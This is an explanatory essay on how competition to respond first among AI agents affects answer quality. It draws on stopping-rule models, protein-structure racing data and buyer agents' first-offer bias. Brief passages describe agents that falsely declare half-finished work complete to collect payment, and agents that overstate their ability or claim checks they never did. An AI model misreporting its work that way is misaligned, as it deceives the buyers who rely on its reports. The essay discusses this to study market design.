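# Races to respond among AI agents and their effect on answer quality

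## What a race to respond is and how it can cost quality

AI agents are programs, most of them running on a large language model, that carry out tasks for a person or a firm, such as searching, sending messages, placing orders and making payments. Increasingly, they deal with other agents. Suppose a user's dishwasher will not drain. The user's agent sends repair firms a photograph and a short description and asks for a quote, and three firms' agents reply. The first answers after two seconds and offers to fit a new pump for $180. The second answers after fifteen seconds with the same diagnosis and a price of $160. The third takes forty seconds because it looks up the error code shown in the photograph, and it offers to clear a blocked hose for $60. The third diagnosis is correct, but by the time it arrives, the user's agent has already accepted the first quote.

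A race to respond is a contest in which responding earlier than rivals raises an agent's chance of getting the task, sale or trade. Such a race need not lead to a bad outcome. If the quickest firm's agent had also read the error code, the user would have had the right repair sooner and at the lowest price. If water were spreading across the kitchen floor, a passable answer in two seconds might be worth more than a perfect one in forty. Whether favouring early responses makes answers worse depends on what agents give up to respond early and what the buyer would have gained by waiting.

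Latency is the delay between receiving a request and responding to it. It includes deliberation time (the time an agent spends working on its answer before submitting it) as well as delays from the network, the queue for computing power and the speed of the chips. A firm can cut latency without losing accuracy by moving its agent to faster hardware. It can also cut latency by instructing the agent to skip the photograph, which may make the answer less accurate. A buyer who sees only a quick reply cannot tell which the firm did.

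Races of this sort arise in at least three settings. In the simplest, agents claim tasks from a shared list. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* documents an experimental feature of the company's coding agent in which several instances work through one list. An instance that finishes a task claims the next free one, and a file lock ensures that only one instance gets a task when several try to claim it at once. This seems to do little harm, because no instance earns anything by claiming a task and by default they all run the same model, so it hardly matters which one claims it. It matters more when a claim brings payment and the agents differ in skill.

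The dishwasher example belongs to a different setting, where agents offer a service to a buying agent. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates such a market, where customers' agents search for restaurants and contractors, question the businesses' agents, receive order proposals and pay. Even without a written rule favouring early offers, there is a race if buying agents tend to accept the first proposal they receive. Every model in the simulation had this tendency, known as first-proposal bias.

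Trading at a quoted price is the oldest and fastest of these races. If someone offers 100 shares at $50.00, whoever's order arrives first buys them. A trade has no right or wrong answer, so "quality" here means roughly how well prices reflect what people know about the value of what is traded.

### Three allocation rules

A first-come rule rewards the earliest acceptable response. The buyer sets the threshold for what is acceptable, such as a price under $200 or a program that passes its tests, and work beyond the threshold earns nothing extra. Which step the agents race to complete also matters. Glama's *taskmarket mcp*, a listing for a tool that connects agents to a marketplace called Taskmarket, shows bounty, claim, pitch, benchmark and auction modes. An agent that claims a task locks it and then works without a rival, so it rushes the decision to take the job. When the reward goes to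 the first acceptable piece of finished work, agents rush the work itself, because a rival may submit while they are still checking theirs.

A sealed-bid auction with a deadline removes arrival order. Each agent submits a bid that the others cannot see, and when the deadline passes the buyer compares all the bids by a rule fixed in advance. A bid that came in at once and a bid that came in a second before the close stand equal. Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*, analyse a version in which agents bid for the right to answer a user's prompt. The highest bidder pays its bid, submits a response and collects a reward that depends on the quality of that response. An agent's value for the prompt is

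v = E[reward − cost | prompt],

so an agent with a 70% chance of earning a $1.00 reward, at a cost of $0.10, values the prompt at $0.60. Even ties go by a rule that looks only at the bids. The auction has troubles of its own, though. Agents bid below their true value to keep some profit, and a strong agent that shades its bid too far can lose to a weaker one. In the worst case the market keeps only about 63% of the achievable value, although Trivedi and colleagues give reasons to expect much smaller losses in practice. The user also has to wait for the deadline, which is a real cost when the kitchen is flooding.

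Stock exchanges commonly use price-time priority, which fills an incoming order from the best available price first and, among offers at the same price, from whichever arrived earliest. If two sellers each offer 100 shares at $50.00, a buyer of 100 shares gets them from the seller who posted first, even by a millisecond. A later seller asking $49.99 would go ahead of both. Speed therefore matters only between offers at the same price, but exchange prices move in fixed steps and ties are common. A more intense race starts when news breaks, as the owner of a standing offer hurries to cancel it before other traders can accept it at the old price. One proposed remedy is frequent batch auctions, which collect orders over a short interval and clear them together at one price.

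### The Contract Net Protocol

The choice between taking the first good offer and waiting to compare is older than language models. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, set out a way for computers in a network to share work by something like contracting, and most later schemes for allocating tasks among agents resemble it. It has four steps:

1. **Announce.** A node with a task, the manager, broadcasts a short description, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid should contain and a deadline.
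2. **Bid.** Idle nodes rank the announcements they have received and bid on one, describing the capabilities that bear on it.
3. **Award.** The manager ranks the bids and gives the contract to one or more bidders.
4. **Report.** The contractor does the work and sends back the result.

Any race happens when the contract is awarded. In Smith's design, the manager ranks each bid as it arrives and awards the contract as soon as one is satisfactory, without waiting for the deadline. Smith chose this to shorten the average negotiation. A better bid may then arrive too late, but Smith remarked that late bids lead at worst to a less than optimal choice of contractor. The race also affects which tasks nodes bid on. In Smith's simulation, an idle node with several types of task to choose from bids on the most recently announced one, without considering which it would do best, because other nodes are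 more likely to have taken the older ones already.

The same protocol can also run without a race. In Smith's main example, a network of sensors that tracks vehicles, each sensor node waits until just before the deadline to bid, in case a nearer manager turns up, and a good spread of sensors across an area matters more than a quick answer. The standards body FIPA (2002) published a version in which the manager evaluates proposals only after the deadline and automatically rejects any that arrive later. JADE, a Java toolkit for building agents, supports both approaches in its *ContractNetInitiator* code. By filling in one of two functions, a programmer can have the buying agent judge each proposal on arrival or all of them together at the end, and this choice may shape every seller's incentives.

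Smith's design also relied on nodes that cooperated on a common problem and on bids that listed plain facts, such as a position and a set of sensors. An open market cannot assume these conditions. A language model's skills are harder to describe in a bid. Bhatt, Del Rosario and colleagues (2025) point out in *COALESCE* that such skills are often qualitative and that the same agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, which makes proposals hard to evaluate.

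### Marketplaces and protocols in 2026

Several standards now cover how agents use tools, exchange tasks and handle payments, but each marketplace mostly decides for itself which agent gets a job when several want it. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, introduced in April 2025, lets agents from different vendors exchange tasks, and each agent advertises its skills in a file called an Agent Card. Google's Agent Payment Protocol handles purchases that agents initiate. For paid jobs, Ethereum's *ERC-8183* specifies a contract that holds the client's money until a designated evaluator marks the work complete, which only the evaluator can do.

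The marketplaces are new. The crypto exchange OKX launched one in beta on June 30, 2026, where agents post work for other agents and receive payment in stablecoins, according to The Block's *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid* (2026). The payments company Circle expanded its own agent marketplace in November, according to EconoTimes' *Circle Launches Managed Payments and Expands AI Agent Marketplace* (2026). On AI Agent Store's *Claw Earn*, the first agent to show interest in a task starts a collection window, a fixed period in which other agents can also show interest and arrival order does not count. The buyer then selects by hand. Choudary (2026), in *Agents*, describes Muse and Instinct as agents that search, evaluate and eventually transact for their users, which would make the dishwasher case ordinary.

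*Diagon* (2026) is a testbed market in which agents hire one another through sealed bids. Tasks that attract no bids go into a pool where the reward rises until some agent accepts. An agent that waits for a higher reward presumably risks losing the task to one that accepts less, so a sealed-bid market can still contain a small race for the tasks that received no bids.

### Accuracy and honesty

The quality of an answer includes both its accuracy, meaning whether it is right, and its honesty, meaning whether the agent truthfully reports what it knows and what it can do. An answer can have one without the other. Suppose a repair agent writes that the pump has probably failed, puts the chance at 60%, and says it has not looked at the photograph. If the problem turns out to be a blocked hose, the agent was honest but wrong. Now suppose an agent writes that it has examined the photograph and found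 a failed pump, when it examined nothing. If the pump happens to be broken, the answer is accurate but dishonest, and a buyer who checks only whether the repair worked will not discover the dishonesty.

Calibration is how closely an agent's stated probability of success matches how often it succeeds. A well-calibrated agent completes about nine in ten of the jobs on which it claims a 90% chance. An agent that completes only 60% of them is badly calibrated but not necessarily dishonest, since it may have no better estimate to give. *MarketBench* (2026) suggests that ignorance explains much of the poor calibration of current agents, which can solve complex tasks but cannot reliably predict which ones, how likely they are to succeed or what the attempt will cost. One way to separate ignorance from dishonesty would be to ask an agent for its estimate when nothing depends on the reply, and again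 when a job does. If the estimate is much higher the second time, ignorance alone does not explain it. The right remedy depends on the cause, because a penalty for false claims can discourage an agent from lying but cannot by itself give it self-knowledge it lacks.

### Four points at which quality can be lost

**The responder stops working too early.** The agent that answered in two seconds never read the error code. Skipping it may have been the right choice for the agent's owner, because if a rival is likely to finish within seconds, another check loses more income in missed jobs than it earns. *How AI agents get hired* (2026), a developer's account of a marketplace design, raises the extreme case of an agent that maximises throughput by declaring half-finished work complete and collecting the money. The account uses this case to explain why the marketplace pays only after the buyer verifies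 the work, but gives no measurements of how often agents do this.

**The buyer chooses too early.** In this case, the sellers may all have done their best, but the $60 quote came after the user's agent had already chosen. Waiting a minute before choosing would prevent this loss. It would keep sellers from rushing only if they knew about the wait, because sellers that expect the buyer to take the first reply will hurry regardless.

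**The bidder overstates its ability.** This can reduce quality even without a race. In a sealed-bid auction with a generous deadline, an agent that wrongly estimates its chance of success at 95% can outbid one that correctly estimates its own at 80%. A race can make the problem worse because an agent needs time to find out whether it can do a job, and one that must claim a job before checking will claim more jobs it cannot do.

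**Hasty or dishonest strategies spread because they win.** This loss builds up over many contests, while the others can happen in just one. It can happen without anyone intending it, because owners copy the settings of agents that earn money and developers train on what succeeded. The agents themselves may also adapt. In *Diagon*, they revise their beliefs as they observe bids and past transactions. If the careful repair agent loses ten jobs in a row, its owner may switch off the step that reads photographs, and then even a patient buyer receives three hasty quotes. Careful strategies can spread too. If wrongly fitted pumps lead to refunds and bad reviews, and later buyers read the reviews, the careful agent becomes the one worth copying. Base's *ERC-8004 Agent Registry* describes shared infrastructure for such a record, with one registry for agents' identities and another for feedback about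 them. How useful the record is to a buyer depends on whether the people leaving feedback can tell a right answer from a quick one.

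## How the risk of being beaten shortens deliberation

The repair agent that skipped the error code may have served its owner well. A simple mathematical model shows when another check stops being worth the risk of losing the job. Suppose an agent that works for a time t answers correctly with probability q(t), which rises with t but more and more slowly. The risk of being beaten is λ, the constant rate at which a rival ends the race. The agent submits one answer and receives a fixed payment only if that answer is first and correct.

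### The stopping rule

The chance that no rival has ended the race by time t is e^(−λt), so the agent's chance of payment is

e^(−λt) q(t).

The slope of this expression is e^(−λt)[q′(t) − λq(t)]. While q′(t) is larger than λq(t), more work raises the chance of payment. The agent should therefore stop when

q′(t)/q(t) = λ,

that is, when the proportional rate at which its accuracy is improving has fallen to the rate at which rivals end the race. Say the agent is at 60% accuracy and there is a 5% chance each second that a rival finishes. One more second puts 5% of that 60% at risk, or three percentage points, so it is worth taking only if it adds more than three points of accuracy. The size of the payment cancels out. A $5 job and a $500 job call for the same deliberation time if λ is the same for both.

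A worked example uses q(t) = 1 − ½e^(−t), with time in units of ten seconds. An agent is right 50% of the time if it answers at once, 82% after ten seconds, and 98% after thirty. Putting this curve into the stopping rule gives ½e^(−t) = λ/(1 + λ). The left side is the agent's error rate, so its accuracy when it stops is 1/(1 + λ) for any λ up to 1. For larger λ, the agent answers immediately and accuracy stays at 50%. If each rival answers at a rate of 0.1, the results are as follows.

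| Rivals | λ | Agent stops after | Accuracy | Chance no rival was earlier | Chance of payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 17 seconds | 91% | 84% | 77% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 4 seconds | 67% | 82% | 54% |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0 seconds | 50% | 100% | 50% |

An agent with five rivals could still work for 17 seconds and reach 91% accuracy, but its chance of payment would drop from 54% to 39%, so it has no incentive to take that long.

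The loss depends on the shape of the curve, however. If an agent needs three seconds to look up a fact, has nothing to submit before then and gains nothing by working longer, it will answer after three seconds whatever λ is. The loss also depends on how urgently the buyer needs the answer. If a correct answer's value to the buyer decays at a rate r, and payment decays with it, an agent without rivals should stop when q′/q = r, and an agent in a race should stop when q′/q = r + λ. With r = 0.1 and λ = 0.4, the race lowers accuracy from 91% to 67%. With r = 1, for example when water is spreading across the kitchen floor, an immediate guess is the best choice even without rivals, so the race does the buyer no harm.

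How long the agent should work also depends on how the buyer treats wrong answers. If the buyer pays for the first answer whether it is right or wrong, the agent can ignore q and has reason to answer at once when it has any rival. If the buyer rejects wrong answers and keeps the race open, only rivals' correct answers count towards λ, so the agent can work longer.

### When rivals respond in turn

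The table assumes that the rivals' behaviour doesn't change. Real rivals face the same choice, and if each hurries because the others do, accuracy might keep falling. Whether it does depends on what the agents know about when their rivals started.

*Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2017) models scientists who each get an idea at a random moment, keep it secret and decide how long to develop it before publishing. The first to publish gets a reward L(m) that depends on the development time m, and the loser gets nothing. When ideas arrive at a constant rate λ, there is one equilibrium, a set of strategies from which nobody gains by departing alone. Every scientist develops an idea for the same time M, where L′(M)/L(M) = λ, which is the same stopping rule as before. Shorter development by rivals doesn't lead a scientist to shorten development in turn, because if all rivals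 publish a month earlier, their papers then appear at the same rate. More generally, with N scientists, each faces a risk of (N − 1)λ.

This result relies on secrecy. If two scientists both know that they had the idea at the same moment, each wants to publish just before the other, and Bobtcheff and colleagues note that development time then falls to zero. In the worked example, two agents that are certain to compete and start together would both answer immediately, at 50% accuracy, compared with 91% when a single rival arrives at a rate of 0.1.

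In the secret version of the race, λ is the rate at which rivals get ideas, not the rate at which they develop them, so the effect of faster agents depends on which rate rises. If every agent thinks five times as fast but λ stays at 0.5, accuracy in the worked example rises from 67% to 91%, because the agents get more done before a rival is likely to appear. If λ also rises fivefold, accuracy stays at 67% and the buyer gets the same quality sooner. Bobtcheff and colleagues draw a similar contrast between researchers who are better at finding ideas, who make the race more hurried, and better tools for developing ideas, which can raise the quality of what researchers publish.

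When scientists differ in ability, the more able ones let their ideas mature for longer. They have ideas more often than their rivals do, so they are less likely to be beaten while they wait. This is mildly good for buyers, since the most able agent may also be the least hurried.

Agents have another reason to wait when they are unsure whether a project is worth doing. *Negative Results in Science*, by Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti, models two players who receive separate evidence about the same risky project. A rival who has not moved yet may have seen something discouraging. Being first is therefore slightly bad news about the project, and players gather more evidence before committing when their evidence is private. Similarly, an agent that finds a well-paid job still unclaimed after an hour might reasonably suspect that other agents noticed a problem with it.

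### Why the most valuable work can be the most rushed

Large payments attract rivals, so agents may take less care over large jobs than over small ones, even though the size of the payment cancelled out of the stopping rule. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) includes this effect in a model of two scientists by adding a stage before the race.

In the first stage, each scientist decides how much to invest in starting a project, and succeeds with probability g, which rises with the investment. In the second stage, a scientist who has started chooses a maturation time m, which determines the quality Q(m) of the result. A project with potential P is worth P × Q(m), discounted at rate r for the delay. Whoever finishes first receives a share w of this value, and whoever finishes second receives a smaller share s. Neither scientist knows whether the other has started. Each believes that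 the other's starting time, if there is one, is equally likely to fall anywhere from Δ before their own to Δ after it.

Working backwards from the second stage, Hill and Stein derive the equilibrium stopping rule

Q′(m)/Q(m) = r + g(w − s) / (Δ[2w − g(w − s)]).

The first term on the right is ordinary impatience, and the second is the pressure of the race. The second term grows when a rival is more likely to have started, when starting times are closer together, and when the gap between first and second place is wider. It equals 1/Δ if the winner takes everything and a rival is certain.

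The project's potential, P, does not appear in this rule either. It matters in the first stage, where both scientists invest more in a more valuable project. Each is then more likely to face a rival, so both stop sooner. As a result, the projects with the highest potential attract the most competition, are completed fastest and are executed worst. A planner who wanted the knowledge and did not care who found it would stop when Q′/Q = r, as would a scientist working alone.

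A buyer who offers a higher bounty for a marketplace job may get worse work, because the money can attract more agents and lead each to hurry. In the worked example, accuracy falls from 91% to 67% when each agent faces five rivals instead of one. A buyer can avoid this by limiting how many agents may enter. But extra entrants are useful when success is uncertain. If two teams each have an independent 50% chance of getting a project started, there is a 75% chance that at least one does. For a job that few agents can do at all, many hurried attempts may be more likely to succeed than one careful attempt.

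### A test on protein structures

Hill and Stein tested the model in structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and upload them to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. In the most common method, a team grows a crystal of the protein, directs X-rays at it and adjusts an atomic model until it fits the resulting X-ray pattern. More time can improve both the crystal and the fit, and the scientist decides when the atomic model is good enough.

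The setting is unusual in that quality has objective measures, which the archive calculates or validates itself:

- **Resolution** is the finest detail that the X-ray data reveal, in angstroms (ten-billionths of a metre).
- **R-free** measures how far the model departs from a portion of the data, about a tenth, that the scientist set aside and did not use for fitting.
- **Ramachandran outliers** are parts of the protein's backbone with implausible angles, which usually indicate errors.

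Lower values are better on all three measures, which Hill and Stein combine into an index where higher is better. To measure a protein's potential, they predict how often other scientists will cite the paper about it, using only facts known before the work began, such as the organism, the gene and the number of earlier papers on the protein. They count a structure as part of a race if a second team had already uploaded its own structure of the same protein before the first team's became public.

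The main comparison is between proteins at the 90th percentile of potential and those at the 10th. The high-potential proteins were about four percentage points more likely to be in a race, on a base of 6%. Teams finished them more than two months faster, but the finished work was about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. All three differences are in the direction the model predicts.

A drop of that size can matter to users. The working-paper version, Hill and Stein (2024), cites a rule of thumb that drug design needs a resolution of 2.5 angstroms or better. About 35% of the structures from university and industry labs in the sample did not meet that threshold.

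The most informative test uses scientists who had less reason to race. Structural genomics groups are publicly funded teams whose mission is to solve a wide variety of proteins and share the results. They published papers on only 19% of their structures, against 83% for other labs. The two kinds of team produced similar quality for low-potential proteins. Quality fell for both as potential rose, but faster in the labs that depended on publishing. From the 10th to the 90th percentile of potential, quality in those labs fell by 0.4 standard deviations relative to the structural genomics groups, and the time they took fell by just over four months.

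### How far the causal reading holds

An alternative explanation is that important proteins are harder to solve, so their structures would be worse even if nobody hurried. When Hill and Stein control for protein size, which strongly predicts quality, the estimated effect of potential shrinks by only about a tenth. The comparison with structural genomics groups also accounts for any difficulty that affects both kinds of team equally.

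But those groups also produced worse structures for important proteins, by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. They may compete a little, since they do publish some papers, in which case 0.4 understates the effect of competition. Or important proteins may be harder in ways that size does not capture, in which case 0.4 is about right and the headline figure of 0.7 is too high. Hill and Stein prefer 0.4 and regard it as conservative.

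The working paper also compares projects led by the same investigator, which rules out the possibility that the differences arise because careless scientists choose important proteins. In this comparison, work on important proteins is still lower in quality, but it is no longer faster by a statistically significant amount. The evidence that quality falls is therefore stronger than the evidence that it falls because scientists spend less time. This is partly because the recorded time begins when a team X-rays its crystal, and so leaves out the work of growing a good one.

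The second is a direct comparison of structures that were in a race with structures that were not. Teams in races finished about five months sooner, but the quality of the two groups' structures was almost identical. Hill and Stein argue that whether a race happened is a poor measure of how much competition the scientists expected, which is what should drive behaviour. They therefore use potential as a stand-in for expected competition, and find a very large effect on quality. That method is valid only if potential affects quality through competition alone, and the decline among structural genomics groups puts that in doubt.

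The published article adds a survey experiment in which Hill and Stein randomly varied how competitive a project appeared to researchers from several fields. Those who believed that competition was intense worked faster and did fewer quality checks. A survey is weaker evidence than observed laboratory work, but because perceived competition was randomised, harder proteins cannot explain the result. Together with the structural genomics comparison, the experiment makes a good case that competition lowers quality, and 0.4 standard deviations is a more defensible estimate of the effect than 0.7.

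Later teams solved many of the same proteins again, and their structures closed about three quarters of the quality gap that Hill and Stein attribute to racing. The first improvement took 3.1 years on average and usually required a new experiment. Assuming $120,000 per structure, Hill and Stein estimate the cost at $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971, or $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion across a wider range of costs per structure.

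These figures probably overstate what racing cost. The upper end counts every repeated structure, including some that a second team was already working on when the first appeared. Even the lower end includes every later structure that improved on the original, and better equipment would presumably have produced some of those improvements anyway. But the figures leave out the cost to drug developers and others of waiting years for a usable structure.

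### Rewards for second place

Teams that lose a scientific race still receive substantial credit, although much of the theory of races assumes that the loser gets nothing. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied 1,611 races in the Protein Data Bank in which both teams had finished before either result became public. The losing papers received 21% fewer citations than the winning ones, which left them with 44% of the two papers' total, and were nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal.

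The structural biologists whom Hill and Stein surveyed overestimated both the penalty for losing a race and the chance of losing one. They expected the loser to receive 59% fewer citations, and they put the chance of being beaten between submission and publication at 27%, when the data suggested 3%. Some of the rushing may therefore come from a mistaken view of the odds, and publishing the true figures might reduce it.

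Under the stopping rule, a second prize reduces the pressure of the race, and one equal to the first would remove it. The following figures assume the accuracy curve from the worked example, a rival who is certain to be in the race, no impatience and Δ = 2, so that starting times differ by up to twenty seconds. If the loser gets nothing, the pressure is 0.5 and agents stop at 67% accuracy. If the second prize is worth 79% of the first for the same quality, as the citation data suggest, the pressure drops to 0.06 and accuracy rises to 94%. If agents believe this same prize is worth only 41% of the first, as the surveyed scientists did, they stop at 83%.

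Some journals reduce the loss from being beaten by offering a grace period in which they will still consider a paper after a rival has published the same finding. A buyer of AI agents' work could do something similar by paying a reduced fee for a correct answer that arrives second. The buyer would then pay twice for one answer, although a second, independent answer has some value as a check. The buyer would also have to keep the first answer hidden, or agents could earn the reduced fee by copying it. The reduced fee also makes entering the race more attractive, which raises g and undoes part of the benefit. Penalties for wrong answers also discourage haste, by making a rushed answer riskier for the agent.

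In the early days of structural biology, a team that had grown a protein crystal could announce it, and by custom other teams left that protein alone. The team could then take its time determining the structure. Hill and Stein point out that this works well in their model because the uncertain part is over once a team has started, so a second team adds nothing. The custom faded as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer.

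Claim mode on an agent marketplace similarly lets one agent finish a task without competition. But claiming a task shows only that the agent was quick, whereas having a crystal was evidence that its owner could probably solve the structure. The marketplace could follow the old custom more closely by requiring an agent to show some real progress, such as a correct diagnosis, before reserving the task for it.

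### From scientists to AI agents

The stopping rule applies to AI agents as well as humans, provided that the reward goes to whoever answers first, the buyer can tell whether an answer is right, and accuracy improves with time. Under those conditions, agents should deliberate less when they have more rivals, and better-paid tasks should attract more rivals. Agent marketplaces lack other features of science, and these differences do not all affect deliberation in the same direction.

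The most important difference is probably in starting times. Scientists begin the same project months apart and in secret, whereas a marketplace sends a request to many agents at once, so Δ is close to zero. Hill and Stein prove that when Δ is small enough and a rival may or may not be present, competitors cannot all settle on a single stopping time. The resulting behavior is easy to work out for the accuracy curve above.

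Suppose two agents could receive the same request at the same moment, and each thinks there is a 30% chance that the other is competing for it. An agent that stops at 70% accuracy, before its rival ever would, has a 70% chance of being paid. An agent that works until it is almost certain is paid only if it has no rival, which is also a 70% chance. Because the chance of payment is the same, the agents spread their stopping times between these two extremes, and on average their answers are right about 83% of the time. If both are sure of having a rival, they answer at once and are right half the time. Answers are therefore more accurate when agents are unsure whether they have a rival than when they know they do, and a marketplace that displays how many agents are working on a task removes that uncertainty.

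A marketplace could also put agents in the scientists' position by sending each one the request at a random moment without revealing when the others received it. If each agent is certain to have a rival and there is no second prize, increasing Δ from 20 to 100 seconds would raise accuracy from 67% to 91%, but the buyer would wait longer for an answer.

Losing also affects scientists and agents differently. A scientist who comes second still has a paper, and builds a career on a few dozen of them. An agent that comes second under a first-come rule usually gets nothing, so its race is closer to winner-take-all than any structural biologist's. But an agent's owner may enter it in thousands of races, so losing any one matters little, and the records of those races give the owner a far better estimate of λ than the surveyed scientists had. Better information would lengthen deliberation for owners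 who, like the scientists, had overestimated the risk, but not necessarily for others.

An AI agent may not choose its stopping time in the way the model assumes. Its owner may set a time limit, or its training may have already fixed how long it reasons. Such an agent will not slow down when rivals leave or speed up when more arrive. The stopping rule then describes the deliberation time that a profit-seeking owner would move towards. An evolutionary model by Leonid Tiokhin and colleagues covers the case where hasty strategies spread without anyone calculating the best stopping time.

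Correcting a rushed answer from an AI agent is, at least in principle, cheaper than improving a rushed protein structure. Improving a structure meant spending another $120,000 and waiting years, whereas a buyer who doubts an agent's answer can often ask a second agent for very little money. But the biologists knew which structures needed improving, because the Protein Data Bank graded every one. The dishwasher owner's quote for a new pump comes with no grade, and the owner may not find out that the answer was wrong until the pump is installed and the machine still does not drain.

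## Buying agents that accept the first offer

How long a seller's agent should deliberate depends on whether the buyer takes the first answer or waits to compare. Language models now make this choice for customers. The most direct evidence of how they choose comes from Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market that Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft released in October 2025.

### How the simulated market works

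Every customer in the simulation has an assistant agent and every business has a service agent. To make a purchase, the assistant sends a search query and gets a list of businesses, with only a name and a description for each. It then asks the businesses it finds promising about prices and amenities. A business can answer with a text message or an order proposal, which lists items, quantities and prices. The assistant accepts a proposal by paying for it.

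Agents in Microsoft's *marketplace protocol* fetch their messages periodically instead of being interrupted by them. An assistant that finds one proposal waiting can pay or check again later, and it may not know whether a better offer is coming.

The customers and businesses are synthetic. A typical customer wants crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The larger version of the market has 100 customers and 300 businesses, and a second dataset replaces restaurants with building contractors. The models tested include GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and three smaller open-weight models.

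A customer's utility from a purchase is

U = V × F − P,

where P is the price, V is the value of having the request met, and F is 1 if the order includes every item and amenity the customer asked for and 0 otherwise. Bansal and colleagues set V at twice the average price of the requested items. If those items cost $11 on average, V is $22. Paying $10 for an order that fits yields a utility of $12, while paying $10 at a restaurant without outdoor seating yields −$10. Consumer welfare is the sum of these utilities over all completed purchases. The assistants' instructions are to meet every requirement at the lowest price, and the formula deducts nothing for time, so the score gives an assistant no reason to hurry.

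### First offers and first listings

The assistants hurried anyway. In one set of results that Bansal and colleagues published, they chose among three proposals as follows.

| Buying model | First offer | Second offer | Third offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

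Qwen3 14B chose none of the offers; it often failed to complete payments anywhere in the market. The other models took the first offer between 60% and 100% of the time across all conditions. The lowest rate was for GPT-4.1 when hiring contractors: it took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

The paper's abstract gives the advantage of responding first as "10-30x". The ratio of first to third offers is 14 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12 for GPT-OSS 20B, but only about 4.5 for GPT-4.1, well below that range. These ratios are also less precise than they look. All the shares are multiples of one fifteenth, so each may rest on as few as 15 purchases. If so, GPT-4.1 bought the first offer nine times and the third offer twice, and an agent with no preference would pick the first offer nine or more times out of 15 in about 3% of such tests. A result of 14 out of 15 is much less likely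 to occur by chance. It is therefore fairly certain that most of these models favour the first offer, but the size of the advantage remains uncertain.

The same models did not favour the first item in a list of search results. When Bansal and colleagues listed three identical businesses and varied only their positions, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. Qwen3 4B chose the last position 57.1% of the time for restaurants and 66.7% for contractors.

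This contrast suggests a cause. An assistant sees a list all at once, but when offers arrive separately, it can pay for the first before the second exists. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the assistants take the first acceptable offer without really comparing. If they are right, a collection window would help, because the assistant would have all the offers before it could buy. A window would help much less with an assistant that reads three offers and still prefers the one at the top.

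However, even frontier models sometimes prefer the top of a list. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) cites another benchmark, ACES, in which shopping agents running Claude, GPT-4.1 and Gemini chose products from the top half of the display 77% of the time. The near-even result in Magentic Marketplace may therefore be partly due to how that market presents its listings.

### Winning ties and losing quality

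Bansal and colleagues describe the businesses in the listing test as identical, but they do not say whether the three competing proposals in the other test were. If the proposals were identical, the test shows how assistants break ties, and a customer who takes the first one loses nothing and saves time. If they differed, some customers presumably ended up with worse ones, but the paper does not report how much worse. Either way, "10-30x" compares how often assistants chose early and late offers. It does not measure how much quality an assistant would give up to get an early one, although the abstract calls it an advantage for "response speed over quality" and later papers have repeated the phrase.

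Other results from the same market suggest that the loss can be small. In one condition, Bansal and colleagues gave each assistant the three businesses that best matched the request instead of having it search. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then came close to the highest possible consumer welfare, even though it took the first offer 93.3% of the time in the proposal test. The assistant may compare businesses earlier, while asking about prices and amenities, and request a proposal only from a business it already prefers. Because all three businesses were good matches, choosing any of them may also have reduced welfare very little.

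*A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) measures how large a price premium cancels a model's position bias, which the proposal test leaves out, though it studies listing order instead of arrival order. Shopping models chose between two identical products, and at equal prices every model strongly favoured the one listed first. The price of that product was then raised until the model chose it only half the time. For models that responded strongly to price, this took a premium of at most 3.2%. It took 14% for GPT-4o mini, and more than 80% for Amazon's Nova Micro and Llama 3.1 8B. So two models can look equally biased when the options are tied, while one would cost its user about $4 on a $130 pair of headphones and the other more than $100. The same method would work for offers that arrive in sequence, by making the first offer steadily worse until the buying agent begins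 to wait.

Bansal and colleagues did not observe sellers competing to respond faster. Their markets were static. Neither the agents nor the environment learned from earlier rounds, so no seller learned that quick replies won or deliberated less as a result. They predict that businesses would gain more from faster responses than from better offers, which Gagan Bansal summarized in a later talk as "speed beats quality". The prediction is reasonable if buyers keep behaving this way, but it is inferred from what buyers did, and sellers might use faster hardware instead of making hastier offers.

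### What accepting the first offer costs

When offers do differ, a simple calculation shows what a buyer could lose. Suppose the quality of each offer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others and of when it arrives. The first offer then has an average quality of 0.5. The best of three falls below some level x only if all three do, which has probability x³, so its average quality is

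∫₀¹ (1 − x³) dx = 0.75.

A buyer that always takes the first offer gives up 0.25, a third of what it could have had. Most of the benefit of comparing comes from the first few offers. The best of n offers averages n/(n + 1), so a second offer adds 0.17, a third adds 0.08, and a tenth adds less than 0.01.

A buyer that automatically accepts the first offer only some of the time loses less. If it does so a fraction p of the time and otherwise picks the best of three, it ends up with the first offer in p + (1 − p)/3 of its purchases, because the first is sometimes the best. GPT-4.1 chose the first offer 60% of the time, which corresponds to p = 0.4 and an average quality of 0.65. A share of 93.3% corresponds to p = 0.9 and an average quality of 0.525. These figures are illustrations and not estimates for the models, since nobody knows how the offers in the proposal test varied.

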